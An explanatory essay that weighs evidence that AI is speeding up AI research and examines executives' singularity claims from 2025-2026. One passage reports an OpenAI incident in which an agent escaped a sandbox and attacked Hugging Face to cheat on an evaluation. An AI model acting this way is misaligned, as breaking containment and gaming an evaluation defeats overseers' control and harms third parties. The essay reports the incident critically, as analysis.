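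The starting code also affects how much AI can improve it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which Claude makes the training code for a small model run faster. The average speed-up rose from about 3-fold in May 2025 to 52-fold in April 2026, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. Agents improved the NanoGPT record by only about 1%, because hundreds of hours of human work had already gone into it. Anthropic warns that the size of the speed-up in its test depends on how much room for improvement the original code leaves, and that the result does not apply to real training runs.

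Repeated jumps could still produce lasting acceleration. Each new AI model may reach improvements that the last one could not, and human discoveries may make further improvements easy to find. If new models come out often enough, the jumps would look like smooth, faster progress. For growth to be explosive on this account, doubling the agents' time horizon would have to bring more than one further doubling in the next generation. A gain from one agent on one problem is therefore weak evidence of lasting acceleration, and a series of gains from successive models, each starting where the last one stopped, would be much stronger.

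### Passing a test and doing useful work

Many measures of AI progress depend on programs that check answers automatically. SWE-bench, for example, gives a model real software with a reported bug and counts the repair as a success if it passes the project's own tests. Chan and colleagues cite a March 2026 study by Parker Whitfill, Cheryl Wu, Joel Becker and Nate Rush, *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*, which found that many proposed changes (pull requests, or PRs) that pass these tests would not be accepted into the project's official version.

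A change can fix a bug and still be hard to read, duplicate existing code or cause trouble later. The benchmark score does not include the time someone must then spend rewriting it. METR found a similar gap in the NanoGPT runs, where it judged only about 70% of the best models' contributions fit to merge by the standards of the person who runs the contest.

Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports a November 2026 finding that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees when given real tasks from its own work. The six included the two models at the top of Epoch's capabilities index.

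Anthropic tried to test research judgement more directly by collecting 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a research session in an unhelpful direction. It showed models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared their answers with the researcher's choice. Claude Opus 4.5 did better than the researcher 51% of the time and Claude Mythos Preview 64%. In a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, models did better only about 20% of the time. Because the first set included only moments when the researcher had gone wrong, the improvement between models is more informative than the comparison with people.

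In a stronger demonstration, Anthropic gave agents the open AI safety problem of how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Over about a week, two researchers closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing power. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. Agents can therefore do original research when success is easy to score, but this result does not show how often that is the case.

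### How much code Claude writes

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its main codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. That figure counts lines in finished products, while the 90% or more that Anthropic's leaders have also cited includes scripts and experimental code. If anything, the 80% figure understates the share of lines written by AI, because the system for tracing authorship misses some of them and the remainder includes code that ordinary software generates automatically.

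A larger share of AI-written code does not necessarily mean faster research. If Claude wrote 80% of the code but engineers spent all the time they saved on checking it, research would go no faster. Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck.

The amount of code per engineer is more informative. It hardly changed from 2021 to 2024, but by the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer was merging eight times as much per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, worked out what it might mean for research. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and AI helps with nothing else, a standard economic formula gives

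gain in researcher output = (gain in code)^½

so eight times as much code means 2.8 times as much research per person. The next step is from people to progress, which also requires computing power. Kwa cites an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt that the overall pace rises with researcher output to the power of 0.55 if computing power stays the same.

| | Taking the code at face value | If AI code is 1.83 times as wordy |
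|---|---|---|
| Gain in code | 8-fold | 4.4-fold |
| Gain in researcher output | 2.8-fold | 2.1-fold |
| Gain in overall pace of research | 1.8-fold | 1.5-fold |

The factor of 1.83 comes from METR's first trial, in which developers wrote more lines per task when they had AI. Its confidence interval runs from 1.22 to 2.57, and the factor may differ for newer models. Researchers may also use AI to write code of little value. Kwa's examples from METR include diagramming all the dependencies in a project and redoing a project's entire statistics for a single check. However, AI probably also helps with reading, planning and writing. Kwa estimates that AI raises researcher output about 2.5-fold, but notes that colleagues at METR disagree.

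How much higher researcher output speeds up research overall is at least as uncertain. With Greenblatt's exponent, the pace doubles when researchers produce 3.5 times as much. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts the figure at about five times. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace would take roughly ten times the gain it observed, or about 40 times the output if that gain was the fourfold one its staff reported. The reported fourfold gain could therefore mean that research has nearly doubled in speed or that its speed has hardly changed.

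The survey answer itself may also be unreliable. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that a staff survey used in that report gave little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

### Research that Claude leads

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a broader measure in September 2026. Anthropic used Slack messages and other internal records to place its research and development work on a scale devised by Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no person involved. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

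Chan and colleagues report that the share of work at AL4 or above rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives the starting figure as less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5.

The 26-fold rise in five months is so steep partly because of the cut-off between levels. If most tasks were already just below AL4, a modest improvement in Claude would move many of them into AL4 at once. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that companies have no standard method for such an index, and that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI systems to judge AI-generated work.

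Even if the 26% figure is accurate, it does not show how much faster research has become. If it refers to working time, Claude's part now takes people no time, and they use the time saved to do more of the other 74%, output would be 1/0.74 times as high, a rise of 35%. The gain would be smaller if supervision takes time, or if Claude leads work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for instance, Claude made more than 800 fixes to reduce a type of software error, which the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. Anthropic would probably never have assigned anyone to the job, so the fixes did not save it four years of work. The gain could be larger if Claude also speeds up the work that people still lead.

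### Agent-workdays at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that, in mid-August 2026, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. OpenAI added up the time its coding agents were running, divided it by eight hours, and compared the result with the days its staff worked. Before June, the agents' total had been lower than the staff's.

A single agent running around the clock provides three eight-hour agent-workdays per day, so the reported ratio is close to one continuously running agent per person. A day spent on a dead end also adds as much to the figure as a day spent solving the problem. If agents became twice as fast at the same tasks, the figure would fall.

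OpenAI published other data that help interpret the number. Researchers ran more experiments per person than at any time since records began in January 2025, but the company also had far more computing power. Agents succeeded more often at tasks of every length, yet more than half of their successes on tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a tiny fraction of what the agents wrote. OpenAI itself expects the overall pace of progress to rise less than these figures. Li and colleagues describe the figures as operational indicators, which do not measure effective research labour or the returns to it.

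Companies also choose which numbers to release. OpenAI reused the 3.1 figure in *The work now within reach*, an essay about its business.

### An outside assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes closer to measuring the speed of research because it starts from results. METR had access to internal data for about 11 weeks, including test scores for unreleased models, and conducted about 15 interviews. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

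METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the current acceleration, and judged that AI was probably responsible for most of it. It estimated that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks had doubled, though it would not have been surprised by a 1.3-fold or threefold increase. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's team had not expected a large acceleration, so it is less likely that they simply found what they were looking for.

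This is the best evidence so far that AI is speeding up AI research, but outsiders can check only part of it. The scores support the claim that progress sped up, but the claim that AI was the main cause depends on evidence that Anthropic mostly redacted, saying it could help competitors. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access to their models.

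The assessment gives another reason to doubt self-reports. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff using the most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive. With Greenblatt's exponent, that would make research almost four times as fast, above METR's whole range. Either the staff overestimated their productivity, or labour matters less than the formula implies, or the newest model's effect had yet to appear in the scores. Even a doubled pace would not show that the loop had passed the threshold for an intelligence explosion.

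### What outsiders would need to see

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes fourteen indicators and recommends using them together, since each can mislead on its own. Several would help turn figures on AI use into estimates of research speed.

| Indicator | What it could help outsiders judge |
|---|---|
| How researchers spend their time | Which tasks still hold research back |
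| Share of research spending that goes on capital rather than people | How far AI and computing power have replaced human work |
| How companies divide their computing power | Whether experiments, training or AI labour is growing fastest |
| Number of researchers | How much of the progress comes from hiring |
| Randomised comparisons of people and AI | How much AI adds on the same tasks |
| Staff surveys, separately for safety and other teams | Whether AI speeds up safety research as much as the rest |

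Data on how researchers spend their time would be especially useful. In Kwa's model, eight times as much code means about 2.8 times as much research whether coding now takes 17% of a researcher's time or still takes half. But if coding has fallen to 17%, other tasks are already a serious bottleneck, and output could never rise more than fourfold even if coding took no time. The formula sets no such limit if coding still takes half. Anthropic and OpenAI could find out which case applies to them by asking their staff to record their hours.

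To improve on existing experiments, METR has suggested shorter, more intensive trials with higher pay, fixed tasks that developers cannot choose, and assigning each developer to work either entirely with AI or entirely without it. The last design would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to take part.

Other indicators concern human control, such as how often companies use AI in high-stakes decisions and how often AI systems try to subvert their instructions. Companies may be unwilling to publish some of these figures. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that governments collect the most sensitive ones confidentially, including the division of computing power and the capital share, and perhaps release only industry-wide totals.

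## How promotional claims came to dominate talk of the singularity

The best-known statements about the singularity in 2025 and 2026 came from executives who sell AI models, computer chips or cars. Most of these statements included no usable definition of the word and no data that an outsider could check. Research on AI progress has grown over the same two years, so some critics go too far when they conclude that marketing has displaced empirical research on the subject, but they are largely right about the executives' statements.

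### The displacement thesis and how to test it

The writer Piero Scaruffi made an early version of the argument in *Intelligence is not Artificial* (2018). He wrote that marketing is what truly accelerates, because companies constantly have to persuade people to replace things that still work. In his view, life would keep changing frantically even if nobody invented anything, and people would mistake the change for technical progress. He attributed 90% of the "accelerating progress" that people experience to management, manufacturing and marketing, but gave no data for that figure. He also put machine intelligence at the level of an automated telephone menu, a judgement that now looks wrong. After Altman's remark of July 2026, the German computer scientist Andreas Dengel made a narrower complaint in *The real challenge of artificial intelligence lies beyond the singularity*, warning against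 the "economisation of the singularity".

If marketing had displaced research, one would expect researchers to publish fewer empirical studies, newspapers to give those studies a smaller share of their coverage, or speakers to stop offering definitions and data. Testing the first two requires counts of papers and articles over many years. Scaruffi instead argues from examples, which cannot show how the share of attention has changed.

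Counting uses of the word "singularity" would also mislead, because many researchers have stopped using it. Fisher and Severini describe how the apparent mysticism of Kurzweil's theory led some people who still expected transformative AI to drop the movement's vocabulary. Much of the work on the same question now appears under terms such as "intelligence explosion" or "AI R&D automation". If researchers drop a word while executives adopt it, a keyword search would suggest that marketing had displaced research, even if the amount of research had doubled.

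In *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, Cam Pedersen took the rising number of papers about "emergent" AI behaviour as a sign of accelerating human excitement. But researchers wrote those papers, so the rise shows more research on a fashionable topic. The count does not separate experiments from commentary, and it does not cover newspapers or companies.

Corporate statements would be easier to test. A researcher could draw a random sample of interviews and earnings calls from each year and record whether the speaker gave a definition, a number and a source for that number. A few famous remarks would not be representative, because they became famous partly for being bold.

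### From research groups to executive courses

In the early 2000s, small non-profit groups organised much of the discussion. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, hoping to hasten the singularity. Within eight months he grew worried that a highly intelligent machine would not automatically be benevolent, and he began working on how to make one safe. John Smart's Acceleration Studies Foundation held its Accelerating Change conferences at Stanford from 2003 to 2005. The Singularity Institute helped launch the Singularity Summit there in 2006.

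Promotion was part of these meetings from the start. Kurzweil, who had published *The Singularity Is Near* the year before, was the main speaker at the first Summit. But the organisers also invited critics, including the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who doubted Kurzweil's timetable.

Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis founded Singularity University in 2008, and it opened the following year at a NASA research centre in Silicon Valley. It was not an accredited university. It ran a summer programme for graduates and shorter courses for executives, who in 2010 paid about $15,000 for nine days. It also supported start-ups, and in 2018 it raised $32 million from investors that included Boeing's venture arm. A business like this gains when its customers believe technology is accelerating, although what it teaches may still be accurate.

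At the end of 2012, the Singularity Institute sold the Singularity Summit to Singularity University. Soon afterwards, the institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and concentrated on mathematical research into AI safety. Singularity University became a for-profit company at about the same time.

The best-known conference on the singularity, and to a large extent the word itself, passed from a research charity to a company that sold courses. This is the clearest institutional case of promotion taking over, but it is a poor example of promotion driving out research, because the charity gave up the conference to do more research. Diamandis remained part of the public discussion through his podcast *Moonshots*, where Musk announced in January 2026 that the singularity had begun.

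### Six statements by four executives

| Speaker and date | Wording | Definition offered | Data offered | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, June 2025 | "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started" | None, except that it happens "bit by bit" | Scientists' reports that AI makes them two or three times as productive | Runs OpenAI |
| Elon Musk, January 2026 | "We have entered the technological singularity" | A point of no return at which AI surpasses human intelligence | None, beyond saying that AI is growing exponentially | Runs Tesla and xAI, which had just raised $20 billion |
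| Demis Hassabis, May 2026 | "We're at the foothills of the singularity" | "The era that we're in" | Examples of progress in agents, coding, science and mathematics | Then ran Google DeepMind, and was closing a product launch |
| Sam Altman, July 2026 | "We are now, like, in the singularity" | None | None | Runs OpenAI |
| Elon Musk, July 2026 | "We are in the Singularity" | None | None, beyond saying that AI is "superhuman at many things" | Sells AI models and robots |
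| Jensen Huang, July 2026 | Talk of a singularity is "all made up" | None | Employment figures | Runs the chip maker Nvidia |

Altman's 2025 essay, *The Gentle Singularity*, is the fullest of these statements. Its most precise figures are for the electricity and water used by an average ChatGPT query, 0.34 watt-hours and 0.000085 gallons, and they have no bearing on whether progress is speeding up. The only figure that does is a two- or threefold gain in productivity, for which Altman cites no survey. METR's first trial showed that people can misjudge even whether AI makes them faster or slower.

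Altman was more careful about the mechanism. He called the help that AI gives its developers a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", and said that this differs from a system rewriting its own code without people. He also made a testable forecast that systems able to find novel insights would probably arrive in 2026, and they did. In *Past the event horizon?*, the journalist Kahn (2025) presented new AI research as support for Altman's essay, which had offered little data.

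The main weakness of Altman's essay is that it describes progress as one smooth exponential curve, which has no special point that could serve as an event horizon. Altman says the curve always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. In Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth warns against using this apparent steepness as evidence of a critical point, because the curve would look the same from anywhere on it.

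The comparison with a black hole also makes the claim harder to refute. Nick Bostrom, in remarks collected in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, explains that someone falling into a black hole could cross the event horizon without noticing any change. If the singularity is like that, an ordinary day in 2026 is no evidence against it. Vinge had expected a runaway faster than any earlier technical revolution. Observers would soon notice such a runaway, so if none came, they could eventually rule it out. A gentle singularity can't be tested this way, and, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) observes in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, people could treat each new ability of AI as another sign that it has arrived.

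Altman made his July 2026 remark on the podcast *Relentless*, days after OpenAI disclosed a security incident. An agent running on two of its models had broken out of a sandbox, a closed environment for testing software, and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. Musk's post that month was a reply to a message about recent advances, including this incident. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the models were still working on a task people had set, and that OpenAI was able to shut them down. Jon Crowcroft, a professor of communications systems at Cambridge, blamed bad network security. A capable agent might escape a poorly secured sandbox whether or not AI progress was accelerating, so the incident is important for safety but weak evidence of a singularity.

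Musk made his January claim in an interview where he also promoted his companies' products. According to LaPresse (2026), he called Tesla's humanoid robot Optimus the most important product ever, said mass production would start in April, and promised large numbers of Neuralink brain implants within the year. In March, Electrek (2026) pointed out that Tesla's sales were falling for a second year and that Musk had moved his predicted date for human-level AI from 2025 to 2026.

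Musk also accepts weak evidence. At the end of January 2026 he saw the "very early stages of the singularity" in Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Ma (2026) noted in *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk to one another* that some of its most sensational posts may have come from people, or from bots that people had prompted. The psychologist Gary Marcus traces Musk's singularity talk back to 2017. Hearing much the same claim from him again after nine years gives listeners little new information.

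Hassabis chose his words more deliberately. He told Albergotti (2026), in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about 'singularity'*, that he and his colleagues had debated whether to end Google's annual developer conference with the line about foothills. He justified the line by saying that agents were becoming useful, coding was "starting to work properly" and AI was speeding up parts of science and mathematics. These developments are real, but his definition makes the statement almost impossible to get wrong, because if the singularity means the present era, people living now are bound to be in or near it.

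A month later he repeated the phrase at Stanford (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026). He called for "smart regulation", worried about a race to the bottom between laboratories, and said that human-level AI could have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution, ten times faster. That forecast is specific enough for later observers to judge. He also had no product to launch there and was asking for regulation of his own industry, which suggests that he believes what he said.

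Huang's dismissal also served a commercial interest. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang calls the AI jobs panic 'complete nonsense'* notes that more AI means more sales of Nvidia's chips. Huang's figures, such as a 20% rise in the number of radiologists, concern unemployment and have no bearing on a singularity. In his Axios interview, *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026), he argued that scaring people away from AI was the greater danger and that overreaction in Washington could slow its adoption.

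On 6 September, less than two months later, Huang declared that OpenAI's new model Astra had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. He wrote that it had been trained on 100,000 Nvidia chips, after deleting an earlier version of the post that put the number at 300,000. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) counts this as his third such declaration. In March he had defined AGI as the ability to create a billion-dollar company, but in September he did not mention that test. Later that month he told CBS News that predictions of AI destroying humanity within a few years were unscientific (*Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*, 2026).

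One can consistently believe that AGI has arrived and that a singularity is fiction. But both beliefs help to sell chips, because the first makes AI seem extremely capable and the second makes it seem safe to buy. Commercial interest therefore does not always encourage people to predict a singularity.

### Marcus on missing definitions

In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, Marcus mainly complains that none of these executives has defined the term. He is right about Altman, but Musk and Hassabis did offer loose definitions. Marcus then tries several definitions and finds that AI meets none of them. The merging of people with machines that Kurzweil expects has not happened. Prices have not collapsed, as they would in an age of abundance, and employers who boasted of replacing staff with AI have quietly hired people again.

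He also argues that technology has not escaped human control, because people could still switch it off. This is true of a model that runs only on its developer's computers, as the Hugging Face incident showed, but less true of open-weight models, because nobody can recall the copies people have downloaded.

Marcus tests for Good's ultraintelligent machine using ten tasks from a bet he made with the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage. They include writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay, drafting legal briefs without inventing cases, and making a Nobel-calibre discovery. In the summer of 2026, he judged that AI could do at most two of the ten.

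That count now looks too low, at least for mathematics. One of the ten tasks is to translate written proofs into a form a computer can check. Hoque's *Frankenstein has left the laboratory, says the man selling Frankensteins* describes how an AI system called Gauss translated a celebrated proof by Maryna Viazovska in a few weeks, after a team had spent nearly two years on it. The solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in September is also a strong candidate for a discovery of the highest rank.

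AI is still far less reliable at some ordinary tasks. The economist Basil Halperin asked GPT-5.6 to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify, and told Roytburg that it succeeded only after he sat "babysitting it for three hours".

Marcus's ten tasks are a reasonable test of Good's machine, but they do not show whether AI could speed up its own progress. A system that wrote terrible screenplays could still do most AI research, and so could cause an intelligence explosion despite failing the test.

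### Riemer and Peter on frozen models

Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, who study technology at the University of Sydney, argue in the university's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) that current systems do not meet Vinge's definition of the singularity. They take it to require that a machine exceed human intelligence and repeatedly improve itself, and argue that current systems do neither. A model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, stay fixed once training ends, so the models that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from doing so.

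They are right about the weights of the models people normally use. An agent can save notes and read them later, but this is a limited substitute for learning. Bostrom compares working with current AI to working with a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job".

Frozen weights do not rule out a feedback loop, however. Good imagined a machine that designs a better machine, and neither has to change while running. If each model helps people build its successor, models can improve from one generation to the next even though each one's weights are fixed. Frozen weights do slow the loop, because most lessons have to wait for the next round of training. They are therefore better evidence for Ord's point about generation time than for the claim that AI cannot improve AI.

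Riemer and Peter also say that every improvement is part of a loop that people start, and that making a model smarter requires new data curated by people. The point about data is partly out of date, because reinforcement learning lets models learn from their own attempts, but the point about people still holds. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), though largely sympathetic to the executives, acknowledges that people still select research goals, validate results and oversee the computing infrastructure. In September, Anthropic reported that none of its research had reached the level where no person is involved. But the share of work that Claude leads had risen quickly, so the objection is less reliable as a prediction than as a description of current research.

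Their claim that AI systems have no goals of their own matters less. A company can give an agent a research goal and leave it running for days, and the results will be the same whether or not the goal is the agent's own in some deeper sense.

Finally, they reject the question of whether AI is more intelligent than people, because "there is no single ladder" that both are climbing. AI is better than almost everyone at some tasks and worse than a child at others. This is a good objection to any claim that AI has passed human intelligence in general. It does not apply to the narrower comparisons that a feedback loop depends on, such as whether AI or people find more improvements to a training program for the same money.

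### Selective disclosure

Selective disclosure means publishing true results while withholding others that would put them in perspective. It can mislead people without any false statements. Suppose a company tracks 20 independent measures of its research, none of which is accelerating, and random variation makes each one look unusually fast in one quarter out of ten. The probability that at least one looks fast in a given quarter is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. If the company published only its most impressive measure, it could announce an acceleration nearly every quarter.

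The remedy is to choose the measures in advance and keep publishing the results even when they are disappointing. Some company data on AI research come closer to this than others, but outsiders usually cannot see which measures a company left out.

Claims about famous problems are also hard to judge without knowing how many problems the model attempted. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI briefed officials in Washington on Astra and, according to Axios, said that the model had solved or substantially advanced ten long-standing problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Ten successes in 12 attempts would mean that the model could solve most problems of that kind. Ten in 1,000 would be a success rate of 1%, which would still be remarkable but would suggest that AI is much less reliable at research.

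Famous problems also have strengths as benchmarks. People outside the company chose them, often decades ago, and many experts had tried and failed to solve them. Anyone with enough training can check a proof. In these respects a solved problem is the opposite of a promotional claim, and it is strong evidence of what AI can do. It is much weaker evidence about whether progress is accelerating, because each problem is solved only once and no two are equally hard.

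The time a model takes to solve a problem can be misleading too. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours, with thousands of agents working in parallel. Even 2,000 agents running for 88 hours would do 176,000 hours of work, or about 88 years for one person working 2,000 hours a year. The work was fast partly because OpenAI could afford to run so many agents at once.

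The proof's origin is also in dispute. Hours earlier, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had released AI-assisted work on related equations. The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* reports that Buckmaster accused OpenAI of copying their unusual approach after word of it spread, and that OpenAI denied it had any access to their work. The proof is equally valid either way, but if people supplied the central idea, it is weaker evidence that AI can do research without them.

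### The Fields medallists' declaration

Three days after the announcement, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, published a joint declaration. Tao (2026) explained in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that the signatories thought the matter too urgent for a longer consultation. More than 7,000 people signed the declaration within a week.

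The medallists accepted that language models can now solve major open problems in many fields, and did not accuse the companies of exaggerating. They objected that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, which is the real aim of mathematics and takes time and contact between people. They called the aims of the companies and of mathematicians "severely misaligned" and saw this as a threat to intellectual work in general.

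Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that the objections "will not age well". He argued that mathematicians' idea of understanding has changed before, as they came to accept symbolic calculation and computer-assisted proofs. The classification of finite simple groups already fills thousands of pages that no single mathematician can fully absorb. Mathematicians might need to work together to interpret an AI system's output, as they sometimes do with human proofs. Tim Gowers, a Fields medallist, also declined to sign and published his reasons.

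Nguyen works for a company with an interest in the question, but his historical examples are sound. They show that mathematicians can learn from proofs nobody fully grasps at first, but not that companies choose problems for what people would learn from them. A company looking for publicity has reason to prefer famous problems.

This disagreement also affects the case for a feedback loop. If researchers have to understand a result before they can build on it, unread proofs add little to further research, and the number of solved problems overstates progress. If AI systems can build on each other's results directly, waiting for people to understand them would no longer slow the mathematics, but mathematicians would lose much of what they value in it.

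### Evidence against the displacement thesis

The strongest argument against the idea that marketing has driven out research is the amount of recent research. When *The Singularity Is Near* came out in 2005, Kurzweil's case rested largely on performance curves and lists of milestones. Since the start of 2025, METR has introduced its time-horizon measure, run two trials with programmers and assessed the pace of research inside Anthropic. Epoch AI has tested whether capability is accelerating, and economists have estimated the returns to AI research and studied bond yields around model releases. Anthropic and OpenAI have published incomplete but usable data on their own research. These examples are not a full count, but so much new measurement is hard to reconcile with the idea that marketing has replaced research.

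Promotional claims can bring research to a wider public. In a business magazine, Roytburg used Huang's announcement about AGI to explain real interest rates and Andrews and Farboodi's study. Live Science and The Week both presented Altman's and Musk's claims alongside the views of sceptics.

Executives may dominate talk of the singularity, but their claims do not seem to have persuaded most people. On the first trading day after Huang's announcement, Nvidia's shares fell by 2%, although those of CoreWeave, a data-centre company closely tied to OpenAI, rose by 15%. In a survey that Halperin helped to run, most respondents, from the general public to AI researchers, expected AI to add about half a percentage point to economic growth.

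Some evidence also suggests that people in the industry mean what they say. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, told the US Congress in 2024 that outsiders often treat AGI as a "marketing ploy" while the engineers pursue it as an entirely serious goal. In August 2026, Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left with several colleagues to found Discovery Loop, a company that plans to automate research, starting with improvements to its own AI. Lilian Weng gave up her role at a company she had co-founded and went to OpenAI to lead work on self-improving AI. Axios calls the upheaval at Google the clearest institutional evidence yet that AI's leading developers expect something extraordinary.

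Such moves are better evidence of sincerity than a remark on a podcast, because people give up time and position to make them, but they are weaker evidence that the developers are right. Founders of a new company also have to convince investors, and sincere experts have been wrong about AI before. I. J. Good, for example, thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built before 2000.

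Promotion may also help bring about what it describes. Fisher and Severini argue that believing in transformative AI creates pressure to build it first. When a claim attracts billions of dollars, the money pays for chips and researchers, which can speed up progress even if the claim was originally unfounded. That makes it harder to separate marketing from what it advertises, though money alone cannot raise the returns to research above the level that an intelligence explosion requires.

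A speaker's interest in a claim does not make it false, and sceptics have interests too. Marcus has a bet on the tasks he uses as a test, and Scaruffi was selling a book. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for work that led to today's AI, calls language models "a dead end when it comes to superintelligence". In March 2026 his company raised $1.03 billion to try a different approach. He would profit if he is right, as Altman would if language models lead to superintelligence.

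## How forecasters should weigh claims of near-infinite progress

Forecasters have to decide how much a claim should change their odds when the speaker stands to gain from it. This is fairly easy if the claim predicts a finite amount of progress by a given date, but nearly impossible if it only predicts a "singularity". With a finite, dated prediction, they can estimate how much more probable the evidence would be if the prediction were true than if it were false, check how similar forecasts have turned out, and divide the remaining uncertainty among several models of growth.

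### From infinity to a number and a date

Any measurement of progress is finite, so to test a claim of near-infinite progress, forecasters have to replace "near-infinite" with a specific threshold. The versions below are only examples.

| Loose claim | Finite version | Where the answer would come from |
|---|---|---|
| The economy is entering a singularity | World output grows by more than 20% in at least one calendar year before 2036 | National accounts |
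| AI progress has taken off | Before 2030, a leading company's models improve ten times as fast for six months as they did in early 2025 | An outside assessment like METR's of Anthropic |
| AI now improves itself | By the end of 2028, more than half of a leading company's AI research involves no person | Company records, with an outside audit |

Any of these could come true without the others. Forecasters should also agree in advance what to do if a measure fails, as METR's time horizon did when models became too capable for its tasks to measure.

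Forecasters cannot score many public statements. For example, *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of forecasts made that year, includes Anthony Aguirre's remark that humanity had "about a year or two left to decide" whether to replace itself with machines. No later event could show that he was wrong.

It also matters which quantity a forecast is about. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton predicted that computers would replace radiologists within five years. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) quotes him explaining that he was wrong because cheaper readings led hospitals to do more scans, and because he had based his idea of the job on a former student who only interpreted scans. AI did become good at that task, and Hinton says that regulators have approved about a hundred systems for it. He needed separate forecasts for what AI could do and how many radiologists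 hospitals would employ.

In *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025), Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari propose a test that needs no threshold. They plot the logarithm of the speed of improvement against the logarithm of capability, and the slope is the feedback exponent p. If capability doubles from 100 to 200 while the yearly gain triples from 20 to 60, the slope is log 3/log 2, or about 1.6. If the slope stays above 1, the result is a finite-time singularity.

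The test works only for quantities with a natural zero. Suppose the best score on an index rises from 130 to 150 while the yearly gain rises from 8 to 15 points. The slope is 4.4, which looks explosive. But the zero point of such an index is arbitrary. If its makers had set it 120 points higher, the scores would be 10 and 30, and the slope would be 0.6. Jafari and colleagues mistakenly treat the slope as independent of where the zero is set.

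### What an announcement is worth

Once the claim is finite, a forecaster can update on new evidence by multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio.

Suppose a forecaster gives a singularity, under some agreed definition, a probability of 5%, which is odds of 1 to 19. An executive then announces that it has arrived. Suppose the probability of that announcement is 0.9 if the singularity has arrived and 0.6 if it has not. The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second, or 1.5. Multiplying the odds by this ratio gives 1.5 to 19, or a probability of about 7%. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 would raise the original 5% to about 34%.

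| Probability before | After the announcement (ratio 1.5) | After stronger evidence (ratio 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 9% |
| 5% | 7% | 34% |
| 20% | 27% | 71% |

The ratio is low because the executive would probably make the announcement even if the singularity were not real. If a real singularity made the announcement certain, the ratio would still be only 1/0.6, and the 5% probability could rise only to about 8%. Silence would be more informative. The executive stays silent with probability 0.1 if the singularity is real and 0.4 if it is not, so silence would cut the 5% to 1.3%.

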